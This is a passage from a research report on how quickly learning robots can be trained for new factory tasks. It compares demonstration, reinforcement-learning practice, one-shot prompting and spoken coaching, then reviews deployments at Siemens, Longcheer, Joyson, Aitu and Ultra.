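| Kernbach and colleagues | About 30 minutes | 68 minutes | 2.3 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 24 hours | 64 person-hours | 2.7 |
| *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* | 10–20 minutes | 30–60 minutes | 3 |

At these ratios, one operator needs four and a half to six hours to record two hours of data. A rough check gives a similar answer. Teleoperated recordings in the BMW study averaged about 20 seconds, so two hours would contain about 370 demonstrations. In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), each demonstration took 48 seconds including the reset, and at that pace 370 would take about five hours.

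Even these ratios may be optimistic for a factory. The collection rates in *SuperSuit* (2026) come from an operator with about 1,000 hours of experience. They include resets and failed attempts, but not the ten minutes of calibration for each hardware setup or the time spent splitting and correcting the recordings afterward.

People then have to check the data, train the model and test it. Training the small model in the 2023 study took about five hours on one graphics card. Chisari and colleagues do not report their training time, so the next table assumes one night. It also assumes that a reviewer watches each recording once at normal speed and each of 40 test trials takes 90 seconds, including the reset. The half hour for setup is from *Real2Sem2Real*.

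| Step | Two hours of data | Eight hours of data |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the robot | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Record demonstrations | 4.5–6 hours | 18–24 hours |
| Review them | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Train the model | One night | One night |
| Run 40 trials | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Total staff time | 8–9.5 hours | 27.5–33.5 hours |

One person working with two hours of data would therefore have a tested robot on the second or third day after the new parts, gripper and any fixture are ready. If the new task went as well as kitting did in the BMW study, that robot would still fail more than one time in five. With eight hours of data, the process would take about a working week and the failure rate would fall to one in 20. More operators and robots could shorten the wait but would not save much staff time.

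A factory also doesn't know in advance how much data it will need. If it tried one hour, then two, four and eight, it would train and test the model four times, which would add three nights. Engineers in a Siemens trial worked this way, with three main rounds of recording, review, training and testing (*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, 2026). Testing also takes longer when the factory needs high reliability. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot fails less than 1 percent of the time, the factory would need to see it succeed in about 300 trials in a row, which would take seven and a half hours at 90 seconds each.

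A week per task is no faster than training a person. New workers at the phone factory that Moon and colleagues studied trained for two or three days, and experienced workers probably need less for a new phone model. But each worker has to learn separately, while a factory can copy a trained model to every identical station. A phone maker with 50 lines could spread the cost of one set of demonstrations across all of them. How well the copies would work depends on how closely the stations match. Physical Intelligence warned that some of its fine-tuned models might be quite sensitive to the robot's setup, although it got them to run on a station that was not in the training data.

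## Can a robot learn a task by practice or from one example?

Robots can do both, within limits. One recent model attempts a new task after a single example a few seconds long, but it succeeds only about six times in ten. Practice can make a robot much faster and more reliable at precise work such as plugging in a cable, but in the best-documented case the practice came after hours of demonstrations. A person can also talk a robot through an unfamiliar task if the robot can already perform something like each step. Learning a task from demonstrations alone may take a robot a working week, and any of these methods could shorten that time.

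### How practice works

A robot trained on demonstrations still builds up small errors during a task, and it works at roughly the speed of a person steering it, which is often slower than it could move. Reinforcement learning addresses both problems through practice. The robot attempts the task many times, a person or a sensor scores each attempt, and software adjusts the controller to repeat the movements that led to good scores.

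The score can be as simple as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Engineers usually discount it so that an earlier success is worth more:

value of a successful attempt = γ^n

Here n is the number of steps the attempt took, and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a success after 66 steps is worth about 0.52 and a success after 146 steps about 0.23. The robot therefore learns to work faster without anyone scoring its speed.

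A score at the end of an attempt does not show which movement caused a failure. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) describes a robot that struggles to fit the filter holder into an espresso machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle much earlier. Developers therefore train a second network, often called the critic, to estimate at each moment how well the attempt will go from there. If the estimate drops right after the grasp, the software can treat the grasp as the mistake.

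HIL-SERL (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applied these ideas to real robots with a person's help. The person watches the robot practice and takes over when it needs correcting, and the robot learns from both its own attempts and the corrections. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems of this kind have learned within hours of robot time to do tasks that involve contact between parts. But those systems mostly trained small networks from scratch, so they did not use what a VLA has already learned about objects and movement.

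### Practicing only the hardest part

Xu and colleagues at Physical Intelligence kept the VLA and used practice to train a much smaller network. A VLA has billions of weights, too many to retrain efficiently in a few hours of practice. It also represents each small piece of a camera image as a long list of numbers, which adds up to far more than a small network can use. The researchers therefore added a network that compresses all these lists into a single short one, the RL token. To preserve useful information in the token, they trained another network to reconstruct the original lists from it. They then kept the VLA and the compression network fixed during practice.

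During practice, the VLA still proposes each movement. The small network, called the actor, receives the RL token, the robot's current position and the VLA's proposal, and returns a corrected movement for the next fifth of a second. Training minimizes

loss = −(critic's estimate) + β · (size of the correction)²

The second term keeps the actor close to the VLA. If β is 0.1, this term adds 0.1 to the loss for a correction of size 1, so the correction reduces the total loss only if it raises the critic's estimate of the result by more than 0.1. Removing this term hurt performance more than removing any other part of the design, because the actor then had to search through every possible movement. The researchers also hid the VLA's proposal from the actor half the time, because otherwise the actor could simply copy it.

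The researchers tested the method on four tasks: driving a 3 mm screw with an electric screwdriver, fastening a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable and plugging a charger into a power strip. Each full task took 30 to 120 seconds, but the robot practiced only the phase that required the most precision, which typically lasted 5 to 20 seconds. The VLA handled the rest, such as picking up the screwdriver. A person decided when to hand control to the actor, judged whether each attempt had succeeded and could step in to correct the robot.

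On the Ethernet task, the VLA was already reliable, so practice mainly made the robot faster. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports the median insertion length in control steps, and the robot took 50 steps per second.

| Who or what controlled the robot | Median steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| VLA before practice | 228 | 4.6 |
| Person, by teleoperation | 146 | 2.9 |
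| VLA and actor after practice | 66 | 1.3 |

Before practice, the robot often touched the socket, backed away and tried again. Afterward, it usually pushed the plug in with one motion. If the plug caught, it kept pressing and wiggled the plug slightly, which no operator had demonstrated. Half of its insertions were faster than every demonstration. However, people gave the demonstrations by steering a robot remotely, and a worker could probably plug in a cable faster by hand.

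The screw was harder. The tip of the screwdriver was about 10 cm from the robot's grip, so tilting the grip by one degree would move the tip by 1.7 mm, far more than the task allows. Practice raised the success rate from 20 to 65 percent, but at that rate the robot would get all four screws right on only about 18 percent of units of a four-screw product.

Most of these tests started just before the difficult phase, with the robot already holding the parts. For the screw and the zip tie, the robot also attempted the whole task. Its success rates were lower there because errors in picking things up carried over into the practiced phase, but practice still helped considerably.

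The researchers also compared their method with others on the Ethernet task. HIL-SERL failed, but this is weak evidence against it, because the test robot ran at five times the control rate of the original HIL-SERL system and lacked that system's limits on where the arm could move. Fine-tuning the VLA on demonstrations mixed with a person's corrections succeeded about as often as the new method but increased speed much less. A factory that is satisfied with its robot's speed might therefore need only this simpler approach.

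### What the 15 minutes leave out

The Ethernet robot needed only 15 minutes of practice data, though the session took two hours because people had to unplug the cable and reset the robot between attempts. Before the session, the researchers had recorded one to ten hours of demonstrations for each task and fine-tuned the VLA on them. In the studies that reported both figures, recording took 2.3 to 3 times as long as the recordings lasted. At that rate, the demonstrations would have taken between two and 30 hours of an operator's time per task. The 15 minutes cover one part of the training stage, as do the tens of minutes in which AgiBot claims its robots learn skills.

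Harder tasks also took more practice. The robot made 400 to 1,000 attempts per task, which produced up to five hours of data. If the Ethernet task took 400 attempts, each attempt lasted 18 seconds, including about two seconds of practice. With the same overhead per attempt, a task with 1,000 attempts and five hours of data would take more than nine hours. A person has to be there the whole time to judge the attempts, even if the parts don't need to be reset by hand. Xu and colleagues suggest that software could do some of this supervision. In some factories, a test fixture that already signals pass or fail could judge the attempts.

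Practice also uses up parts. Manufacturers typically rate an Ethernet socket for hundreds of insertions, but the tiny connectors inside a phone for a few dozen at most. At 30 insertions per connector, 400 attempts would wear out about 14 boards, not counting any the robot broke. This is a minor cost for a phone maker, but a contract manufacturer preparing a batch of 50 units may not have 14 boards to spare.

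### Practicing whole tasks

Physical Intelligence had already used practice on whole tasks to train π\*0.6, a model it announced in November 2025. The training method, Recap, begins with demonstrations. An expert then watches the robot work and takes over when it makes a mistake, which shows the model how to recover from errors it actually makes. The robot also practices by itself.

Recap retrains the entire VLA. The software labels each recorded action as good or bad, depending on whether the critic's estimate rose or fell, and trains the model on all the labeled actions. In production, the software prompts the model for good actions only. The model can therefore learn from failed attempts without learning to repeat them.

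Both the success rate and the output per hour more than doubled on the espresso task. The robot made espresso drinks from 5:30 in the morning until 11:30 at night, and in a factory it assembled and labeled 59 boxes for chocolates without interruption. These runs show more endurance than most laboratory tests, but the robot was slow, completing fewer than 16 boxes an hour in Physical Intelligence's tests. The company describes Recap as a method for large-scale data collection, which makes it better suited to a job that will last for years than to one that changes every week.

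The results of this practice can carry over to other models. The company trained its next model, π0.7, partly on recordings from π\*0.6's practice, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report in *π0.7* that this single model roughly matched the separately trained versions of π\*0.6 at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and was faster at some of these tasks. When they left such recordings out of the training data, performance fell. If the same holds for factory work, a robot could practice with a common connector in one plant, and the supplier could include the result in a model for every other plant. Manufacturers would have to share recordings of their products, which many may refuse to do.

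### One example as a prompt

GEN-1.5, which Generalist released in August 2026, can attempt a new task without any training on it. The model has a 30-second memory that normally contains recent video, sensor readings and movements. An operator inserts into this memory a 3- to 12-second recording of someone doing the task, usually with handheld grippers. The model then predicts movements that fit both the recording and the current camera images. None of its weights change, so the robot can start immediately, and the operator can switch tasks by inserting another recording.

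Language models work in a similar way when a user includes an example in a prompt. According to Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the company did not train the model to learn from one example, and the ability emerged during more than eight months of pretraining. It is unclear why, but physical work is repetitive, so a model that learns to predict the next movement may also learn to continue a pattern it has just seen.

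Across ten tasks, such as opening jars, pulling zippers and taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59 percent of the time on average. Training on five minutes of data per task raised the average to 83 percent in ten steps, each a single adjustment of the weights. After a single step on one minute of data, the robot succeeded 66.5 percent of the time, though Generalist tested this on only one task.

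Five minutes of data contained about 50 demonstrations, which is near the low end of what other models need for a new task. The amount of computing needed for training has changed more. Generalist AI notes that earlier robot models could take tens of thousands of training steps. If the model no longer had to train overnight, factory staff could record demonstrations, train the model and test it in one morning, then record more examples that afternoon based on which attempts failed.

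The tasks were simple and short, and none that Generalist describes is as precise as fitting a connector inside a phone. The company does not say how many trials it ran. It says that skills learned from a prompt are more brittle than those learned through fine-tuning, and it presents prompting as a quick way to reach basic performance before further training. Its earlier model, GEN-1, reached a 99 percent success rate on several tasks with about an hour of robot data for each.

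The 30-second memory is also a problem for assembly. At the phone factory that Moon and colleagues studied, the work at each station took 20 to 30 seconds. An example that long would leave the robot zero to ten seconds of memory for what it was doing. Staff could split the job into shorter examples. Generalist put two examples in the memory, one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking money out of it, and the robot did both in sequence, adding the movements in between. But longer jobs would need some way to swap examples partway through.

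The model also worked with examples recorded in a simulator, and in some cases the robot copied a person who did the task by hand in front of its cameras. An engineer could therefore prepare an example for next year's tablet before the first real one exists, so part of the training could happen while the line is still making the old product.

Lightly trained versions of GEN-1.5 improvise more. After training on a few minutes of brushing a block into a bowl, the robot used a banana when it had no brush, and when it had a dustpan, it used that to lift the block. Another version removed a sheet of paper that covered the bowl. Such improvisation could keep a production run going when a cable is upside down in its tray. However, some versions trained only to put one block in a bowl also began sorting blocks by color. A manufacturer whose customer has approved a specific procedure would not want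 a robot to add steps.

### Talking a robot through a task

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026, can follow spoken instructions for tasks that are not in its robot data. When researchers told it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it completed part of the task after a few false starts, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person coached it one step at a time, with instructions such as "open the air fryer." The coached tasks took up to five minutes, far longer than anything GEN-1.5 did from a prompt.

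To replace the coach, the researchers trained a second model on the instructions from several coaching sessions. This model generates the next instruction based on the scene. On five tasks with no recorded demonstrations, the robot then worked about as well alone as it had with a coach.

π0.7 can also follow instructions that contradict its training, which is important in a factory. A model that has done a job the same way many times tends to repeat it and ignore new instructions. Ai and colleagues tested this by asking robots to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin, the reverse of their training data. π0.7 did this much better than earlier models. A robot that has plugged a cable into the right-hand socket 100,000 times would need the same ability when the socket moves to the left. In another reversed task, moving food from the microwave to the fridge, π0.7 needed help from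 an image model that drew what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

π0.7 can also use skills on a robot that has never performed them. The researchers had recorded laundry folding on small, light arms, then asked the model to fold shirts with a pair of much heavier UR5e industrial arms. It succeeded 80 percent of the time. Ten expert operators, who had averaged 375 hours of teleoperation but had never folded a shirt with those arms, managed 80.6 percent over 30 trials. The robot also gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms, where operators of the small arms had tilted the gripper. Product changes often require a new gripper, so a model that can adapt to different hardware could save a factory from recording its demonstrations again. The shirt test supports this only indirectly, and the work was not very precise. Each fold could be up to 5 inches (13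 cm) out of line, although a trial counted as a success only if the finished shirt was also neat.

Overall, π0.7 succeeded 60 to 80 percent of the time on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot, and often more than 90 percent of the time on familiar ones. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell what is unfamiliar because their data is so large and varied. The company searched the data and found two recordings of robots closing air fryers, along with some related data from another laboratory. A factory also can't easily find out whether its new part resembles anything in the supplier's data until it tries the robot on that part.

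### Matching the method to the changeover

The results below show how much preparation each method needed and what kind of work it could do afterward. The success rates come from different tasks, so they do not show which method is best.

| Method | Preparation for a new task | Success rate | Precision | Length of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with an RL token | 1–10 hours of demonstrations, then 15 minutes to 5 hours of practice data | 65% on the screw, up from 20% | Often under a millimeter | 5–20 seconds practiced, within a task of 30–120 seconds |
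| One example as a prompt | 3–12 seconds of demonstration | 59% | Zippers, jar lids | A few seconds |
| Ten training steps | 5 minutes of demonstrations | 83% | Zippers, jar lids | A few seconds |
| Spoken instruction | Several coaching sessions | 60–80% | Kitchen items, clothes | Up to 5 minutes |

The methods that need the least preparation have worked on tasks that tolerate fairly large errors, while the one that can place a screw needed hours of demonstrations. Much of electronics assembly is precise work, so a factory can't yet assume that a robot will learn it in seconds. Loading trays or packing boxes takes less precision, and a robot that learns such a job from five minutes of data comes much closer to matching a worker who needs one or two demonstrations.

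Practice looks most useful for a new variant. If the tablet's socket moves a few millimeters or its cable gets stiffer, most of the old demonstrations may still apply, and the robot would need to practice only the insertion. That could take as little as two hours, as it did for the Ethernet cable. Xu and colleagues did not test this, because they collected demonstrations for each task and trained each actor from scratch. A better test for manufacturers would train a robot on one connector, switch to a slightly different one, and measure how much practice it needs to recover its old success rate.

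Spoken instruction could handle variants that change the order of the work or where things go, such as peeling off a protective film before plugging in the cable instead of afterward. It is less suited to changes in how the parts feel, because a supervisor can tell the robot to push harder but can't specify exactly how hard to push or which way to wiggle the plug. Generalist AI similarly says that joining Lego bricks is far easier to convey by example than by description.

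A new product would probably require a combination of methods. An example or some coaching could get the robot through the easy steps on the first day. The factory could then record demonstrations of the steps that failed and have the robot practice the most precise ones. The robot could also produce some of the demonstrations itself. Suppose staff need 370 successful recordings, about two hours' worth, and the robot succeeds 59 percent of the time from a prompt. It would have to make about 630 attempts, which at 48 seconds each would take more than eight hours. A teleoperator would need only about five, but the person resetting the parts for the robot would not have to know how to steer it.

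Physical Intelligence says that in October 2026 it opened a test version of a service that lets other companies upload data, fine-tune its models and run them on their own robots. The company didn't mention practice on the robot in its announcement, so a manufacturer that wants submillimeter precision may still need help from specialists.

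## What has happened when these models went into factories?

Robots that learn have done useful work in a few factories, usually on one repetitive task at a time and often after months of preparation. The best results come from a tablet line in China, where eight robots completed 99.99 percent of their tasks over six days. At a Siemens factory in Germany, engineers had about two weeks on site to adapt a robot to one packing job, and its success rate disappointed them. Nearly all the figures come from companies that make, sell or use the robots, and none has given a measured time for switching between products.

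### Packing accessory bags at Siemens

The Siemens trial, described in May 2026, took place in Erlangen. A pair of robot arms had to pick up a transparent bag holding a manual and a connector cable from a pile of similar bags, then push it into the space left in a cardboard box that already contained the product. Nothing could stick up above the product, because the box had to close flat. The job is hard for a robot because the edges of transparent bags are difficult to see in a pile and the contents slide around when the bag moves.

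The engineers used Physical Intelligence's π0.5. They began in a copy of the work cell at a Siemens laboratory, where they recorded about 900 demonstrations and looked for a method that suited the robot. A person would shake the bag to settle its contents and curl it to fit the gap. The engineers gave up both movements because neither was easy to teleoperate consistently. π0.5 also has no memory of what it has just done, so repeated motions like shaking are hard to reproduce. In the new method, one arm lifted the bag by an empty part, let gravity settle the contents and placed the bag in the box. The other arm pushed in anything that stuck out and pressed the bag flat.

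They also 3D-printed new fingertips for handling plastic bags, installed light panels to keep the lighting constant, and added fixtures to hold the box and bin in place. They put a lot of effort into the teleoperation software, because a delay between the operator's hand and the robot's arm makes people overcorrect, and the model then learns from jerky demonstrations. They could reuse the software for the next job, but they might have to replace the fingertips and fixtures.

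The engineers then moved to the factory, where they had about two weeks. They started with an easy version of the task and made it harder in each round.

| Round | What the robot faced | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer bags, all easy to reach, with their contents on one side | 693 |
| 2 | The same, but the robot had to move some bags before grasping them | 199 |
| 3 | A dense pile of bags with their contents scrambled | 1,401 |
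| Between rounds | Recovery from failed grasps and other mistakes | 242 |

The 2,535 factory demonstrations lasted about ten hours in total, an average of 14 seconds each. At the pace of the laboratory studies, recording them would have taken an operator 23 to 30 hours. People also reviewed every demonstration and discarded fewer than 5 percent. The model had to succeed at least 70 percent of the time before the engineers went on to the next round.

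In the final test, the robot tried to empty bins of 30 bags, with a limit of one minute per bag. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* reports that success rates "did not meet expectations" but gives no figure. In the two hardest trials, some of the bag's contents ended up on top of the product in 65 percent of failed attempts. The robot picked up more than one bag in 23 percent, did not push the bag fully into the box in 15 percent, and grasped badly or not at all in another 15 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because some attempts failed in more than one way.

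The breakdown allows a rough estimate of the missing success rate. In one trial, two kinds of failure each accounted for 7.7 percent of the failed attempts and another for 23 percent. Those shares match one and three failures out of 13, so the robot probably failed on about 13 of the 30 bags, a success rate of about 57 percent. The shares also fit 26 failures, a success rate of about 13 percent, but that would be a steep fall for a model that had recently passed 70 percent on easier versions of the task.

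Some of the failures look fixable. The engineers found that many began with a camera that had a poor view of the bag or the box, and they suggest also using the camera on the second arm. To record recoveries, an operator steered the robot into a failure and then corrected it, so the staged failures may not have resembled the real ones. The engineers wish they had instead let the model run until it made a mistake and then had a person take over. The trial is therefore better evidence of what a capable team can do in two weeks than of the limits of π0.5.

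The most worrying failure for product flexibility was a small snag. The hook on an Ethernet cable sometimes caught on the manual and kept the robot from pushing the cable into the gap. A worker would see the problem and unhook it. A factory that put a different accessory in the bag might discover a new snag like this and have to record demonstrations for it. Siemens did not report trying a second accessory or task.

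### AgiBot's robots at Longcheer

AgiBot announced its first pilot with the contract manufacturer Longcheer in November 2025. According to The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025), the company said robots could learn new skills in tens of minutes by practicing on the factory floor, and that they completed 100 percent of their tasks over extended operation. It also said changing products would require only minimal hardware adjustments. The article doesn't include the number of attempts, and AgiBot described the conditions as "near-production," so the pilot provides little evidence of how the robots would perform on a full line.

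The following month, AgiBot's G2, a two-armed robot on wheels, started work on a secondary line at Longcheer's plant in Nanchang. It joined the main production line in March 2026. Its job was to take a finished tablet from the conveyor, put it into a test machine, and then return it or, if it failed the test, set it aside. People still did the earlier stages of production by hand when a reporter visited in June for National Business Daily's *从跳舞打拳到进厂干活* (2026).

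A Longcheer executive explained to the newspaper how the robot places a tablet in the test machine. The robot uses a low-resolution camera near its gripper to read QR codes on the conveyor and the machine, which mark roughly where it should go. Force sensors guide the rest of the movement. If the tablet doesn't settle properly, the robot lifts it and tries again, a skill it learned through practice. Because the robot can tolerate small errors, it doesn't need exact coordinates, and AgiBot says it doesn't need custom tooling either.

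It is less clear how much of this depends on a foundation model. AgiBot lists a VLA, reinforcement learning and navigation among the parts of its system, according to 证券时报's *智元加速“部署态”规模化落地 开启全球首个3C产线质检工段全覆盖机器人作业直播*. The public accounts don't describe what the VLA does at the test stations, and QR codes, force sensing and a placement skill learned by practice could handle most of the work. The results are therefore stronger evidence about learning robots in general than about VLAs.

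In April, AgiBot announced that the robots were in regular production. AGIBOT (2026) reports a success rate of over 99 percent, less than 4 percent of time lost to stoppages, and 36 hours to integrate the robots into the line. The 36 hours came at the end of a four-month project. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) attributes the short integration time to a simulated copy of the line, which replaced months of debugging on site. Much of the setup was therefore external in Shingo's sense, meaning that it was done without stopping the line.

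That month, the robots also worked an eight-hour shift on a live broadcast and completed 2,283 tasks without an error. If the tasks were independent, the failure rate would be below about 0.13 percent with 95 percent confidence. This is much stronger evidence than the 40 or so trials in a typical laboratory study, although AgiBot chose which day to broadcast.

### How 310 tablets an hour fits a 20-second cycle

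AgiBot reports a throughput of up to 310 tablets an hour and a cycle time of 19 to 20 seconds. One robot with that cycle time could handle only 180 to 189 tablets an hour. AgiBot does not explain the difference, but 310 is most likely the rate of the whole line, with two robots sharing each test.

The June broadcast supports this. By then, eight robots covered four kinds of test: multimedia, audio, unwanted radio emissions and antenna coupling. If AgiBot divided them evenly, each test had two robots, which together could handle 360 to 379 tablets an hour. 高 (2026) reported in *智元精灵G2开启全球首个3C产线质检工段全覆盖真实作业直播* that the line processed 3,086 tablets in 10 hours and 13 minutes on the first day, or 302 an hour. Over the six days, the robots completed 64,828 tasks for 17,625 tablets, or 3.7 tasks per tablet, which is close to one for each test.

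The April shift also fits if two robots worked it, as reported from the factory in *打破两个全球纪录，智元第1.5万台机器人下线，6天直播成功率99.99%* (2026) by the Shanghai newspaper 上观新闻. Each robot would then have completed a task about every 25 seconds. Our Today's *Chinese humanoid robots deployed on assembly lines for precision tasks* (2026) reports four robots, which would mean that each completed a task every 50 seconds and spent a lot of time waiting.

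The robots are still a little slower than people. An AgiBot project director put their efficiency at 80 to 90 percent of a worker's, according to 证券时报's *机器人“进厂”成本等于2年人工成本？*. The robots' cycle time is 19 to 20 seconds, so a worker would need roughly 15 to 18. The slower pace may not have reduced Longcheer's output. Over the six-day run, about 64 hours in all, each robot averaged one task every 28 seconds, so it presumably spent about a third of its time waiting for a tablet or a test machine.

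### Six days in public

In the June run, the robots worked alongside Longcheer's workers from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. each day. A success rate of 99.99 percent over 64,828 tasks means about six or seven failures, or roughly one a day. The line needed that reliability because the robots together completed about 1,000 tasks an hour, so a 99 percent success rate would have meant about ten failures an hour.

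*China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (Zhang, 2026) describes the best-documented failure, which began when a robot lost communication with a test machine. Two tablets ended up stacked, and a person had to separate them. The robot reported the fault and moved to another station, which a programmed arm bolted to the floor could not have done. It returned to work about two minutes later.

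AgiBot and Longcheer had also fixed about 60 problems before the broadcast. Some robots had collided after misreading their sensors, and some commands had gone missing because the robots and the test machines used incompatible communication protocols. Faster learning would not have prevented the missing commands, which were an integration problem that a conventional robot could also have had.

Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026) points out that a 99.99 percent success rate does not show, among other things, how long the robots usually take to recover from a fault or how many engineers support them. The number of engineers matters most for the comparison with human labor, because a robot can complete nearly all its tasks and still need as much engineering support as Fideltronik's early robots did.

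Longcheer already had another way to automate this work. The Longcheer executive told National Business Daily that the company uses robot arms widely to test phones and tablets, although one account of the April shift called the sequence of movements impossible for programmed automation. The executive preferred the G2 because staff can train it away from the line, send the result to every robot, and move robots to other jobs when orders change. Longcheer would rely mostly on robots when orders are low and add people at the peak, so people would still provide much of the volume flexibility.

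### A second job at Longcheer

AgiBot says retraining the robots for a new product takes no more than four hours. Recalibration takes as little as five minutes according to Our Today, or 15 according to Leitech, a technology news site. These times would be impressive for loading a test machine, and they are plausible because most tablets are flat, rigid and similar in size. But neither company appears to have published a timed example that names the old and new tablet models and gives the hours until the line was back at full speed. The six-day broadcast would have been much more informative if it had included a changeover.

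Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics business, was more cautious about new tasks. According to Zhang, Li said that the robots cannot yet learn a task by seeing it once, and that algorithm engineers have to train them further for every new application. This doesn't contradict the four-hour claim, since a new tablet at the same test station is a variant of an old task, but it suggests that the robots adapt much less easily to a new job than to a new tablet model.

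On November 27, 2026, AgiBot announced that its robots on Longcheer's production line were also installing speaker modules, according to 第一财经's *智元精灵G2在龙旗科技产线承担喇叭BOX安装任务并实现并线生产* (2026). They had previously only loaded and unloaded test machines, so this is their first reported assembly work there. AgiBot says the same robot can do both jobs without custom modifications. That would be a clear advantage over a dedicated machine, but the company has not said how long the preparation took, how fast the robots work or how often they fail. In June, it had expected its robots to begin precision assembly in factories in the third quarter.

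AgiBot may have missed its target of 100 robots at Longcheer by the end of September. Neither company seems to have announced that it was met, and Gasgoo was still describing the eight-robot installation in late November. A shortage of robots probably wasn't the reason, because AgiBot built its 20,000th in September, according to Gasgoo's *AGIBOT Reports Nearly RMB 2 Billion in H1 Revenue* (2026). An AgiBot executive told China Daily that the main obstacle to wider use was finding enough jobs that make commercial sense.

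The cost of the Longcheer robots may explain some of the delay. Leitech estimates that a humanoid robot that replaces two workers in an electronics factory each year saves about 140,000 yuan in wages but costs about 180,000 yuan in depreciation and maintenance. AgiBot's project director said a G2 costs about as much as two years of labor. The two estimates are compatible if the director meant the labor of two workers, or 280,000 yuan over two years, and Leitech wrote off the robot within about two years. A robot that lasted longer would cost much less per year, so it matters to the owner whether it can take on a second or third product.

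AgiBot is now trying to repeat the result at Lens Technology, another electronics manufacturer, where it plans to install dozens of G2 robots on phone-testing lines. The job is similar to the one at Longcheer, so the time the installation takes will show how much of the first project carries over to a new customer. Lens has not yet released long-term results.

### Seat belts, garments and parcels

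At a Joyson factory that makes car safety equipment, a G2 robot averaged 15.28 seconds per cycle, compared with 18 seconds previously, with a success rate of about 99 percent. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) appears to describe the same trial. It reports that the robot tapped holes in aluminum seat-belt parts and was about one-third more productive than a worker, based on the worker's 18 seconds and the robot's best time of 12.9 seconds. Using the robot's average time instead, the gain in output is 18 percent.

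Failures would reduce that gain. Over 100 cycles, the robot saves about 270 seconds and fails once. If someone clears each failure in less than four and a half minutes, the line still saves time. But the robot would fail more than twice an hour, so a person would have to stay nearby.

Aitu, a Chinese sewing equipment maker, is testing robots in garment factories. The robots separate pieces of fabric and place them in sewing machines, which is difficult because cloth slips and stretches. Aitu reports a 97 percent success rate at separating the pieces, but only for a single type of product and fabric. Its general manager told Xinhua that a robot trained on one material may struggle with another. Garment factories change materials often, so the success rate on a new fabric may matter more to Aitu's customers than the 97 percent. Aitu did not tell Xinhua how fast the robots are compared with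 workers.

The clearest example of a VLA in regular commercial use is in a warehouse. Ultra, an American robotics company, uses Physical Intelligence's π0.6 to pack online orders for its customers. In an account published by Physical Intelligence (2026), Ultra says that a robot worked a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy and that its robots can start useful work within hours of arriving at an existing workstation. That speed depends on Ultra having already packed orders with two previous versions of the model and collected data from its own robots.

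The account does not define autonomy for Ultra's robots. Weave, a laundry-folding company also in the account, measures it as a share of total time. If Ultra does the same, a person controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and one remote operator could in theory look after 27 robots. The practical number would be lower because several robots will sometimes need help at once, and some would have to wait. A warehouse can usually tolerate a parcel that is a minute late, but the same delay on an assembly line may leave the next station without work.

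Ultra's robots also handle more variety than the others. Each order may contain a different item in different packaging, so the robot has to adapt many times an hour without new training. Conventional robots have rarely had this kind of mix flexibility. But packing allows much larger errors than plugging in a phone connector, so Ultra's experience is better evidence about packing and kitting in factories than about assembly.

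Adding data from regular work to the pretraining also seems to help. Ultra's robots packed more items per hour after Physical Intelligence added Ultra's data. At Weave, the same step halved the number of times a person had to intervene per load of laundry. If factories see similar gains, a robot supplier with many customers could offer quicker changeovers than one that starts over at each plant.

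The table compares the five trials. For Longcheer, it covers the test stations, because AgiBot has published no results for the speaker work.

| Task | Preparation | Success rate | Speed | Human help | Reported by | Second task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing accessory bags at Siemens | About 900 laboratory demonstrations, then two weeks on site | Not given, probably about 57% | Not given; limit of one minute per bag | Not given | Siemens | None reported |
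| Loading tablet testers at Longcheer | Four months for the first station, one to two weeks for later ones | 99.99% over six days | 80–90% of a worker's | At least once in six days | AgiBot and Longcheer | Yes, installing speakers |
| Processing seat-belt parts at Joyson | Not given | About 99% | 15.28 seconds, compared with 18 before | Not given | Robot supplier | None reported |
| Separating fabric in garment factories | Not given | 97% for one fabric | Not given | Not given | Aitu | Yes, other fabric handling |
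| Packing online orders in warehouses | Hours at a new site, after earlier deployments | Shown only in a chart | Shown only in a chart | 3.6% of a shift | Ultra | None reported, but items vary constantly |

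## Which parts of a changeover does robot learning leave in place?

Robot learning leaves most of a changeover in place. If training takes up four days of a ten-day changeover and a foundation model makes it instant, six days remain. The changeover is then about 1.7 times as fast, and a better model cannot improve on that. If training is a share f of the total, eliminating it can speed up the changeover by at most

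maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

This assumes that the stages happen one after another. If staff can train the robot while toolmakers finish the fixtures, instant training saves fewer than four days. But a robot that can see and feel what it is doing may work with simpler equipment, which would shorten some of the other stages.

### Fixtures and part feeding

A fixture keeps the part in a known position and holds it still. Better perception can replace only the first function. If a robot presses a screen into a loose tablet case, the case slides away. A second arm could hold the case, but that arm can't do anything else in the meantime.

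A conventional cell also has many small devices that track the parts. Inbolt's *The missing execution layer* lists sensors that detect parts, encoders that follow the conveyor, and switches on the fixture that confirm loading, all wired to a controller. If the fixture shifts by 2 mm, the robot keeps following its programmed path until it jams, misses or makes scrap. A camera can replace most of these devices and let the robot correct its path. Inbolt, which sells software for this, claims work on a new variant then takes hours instead of a month, but gives no measurements.

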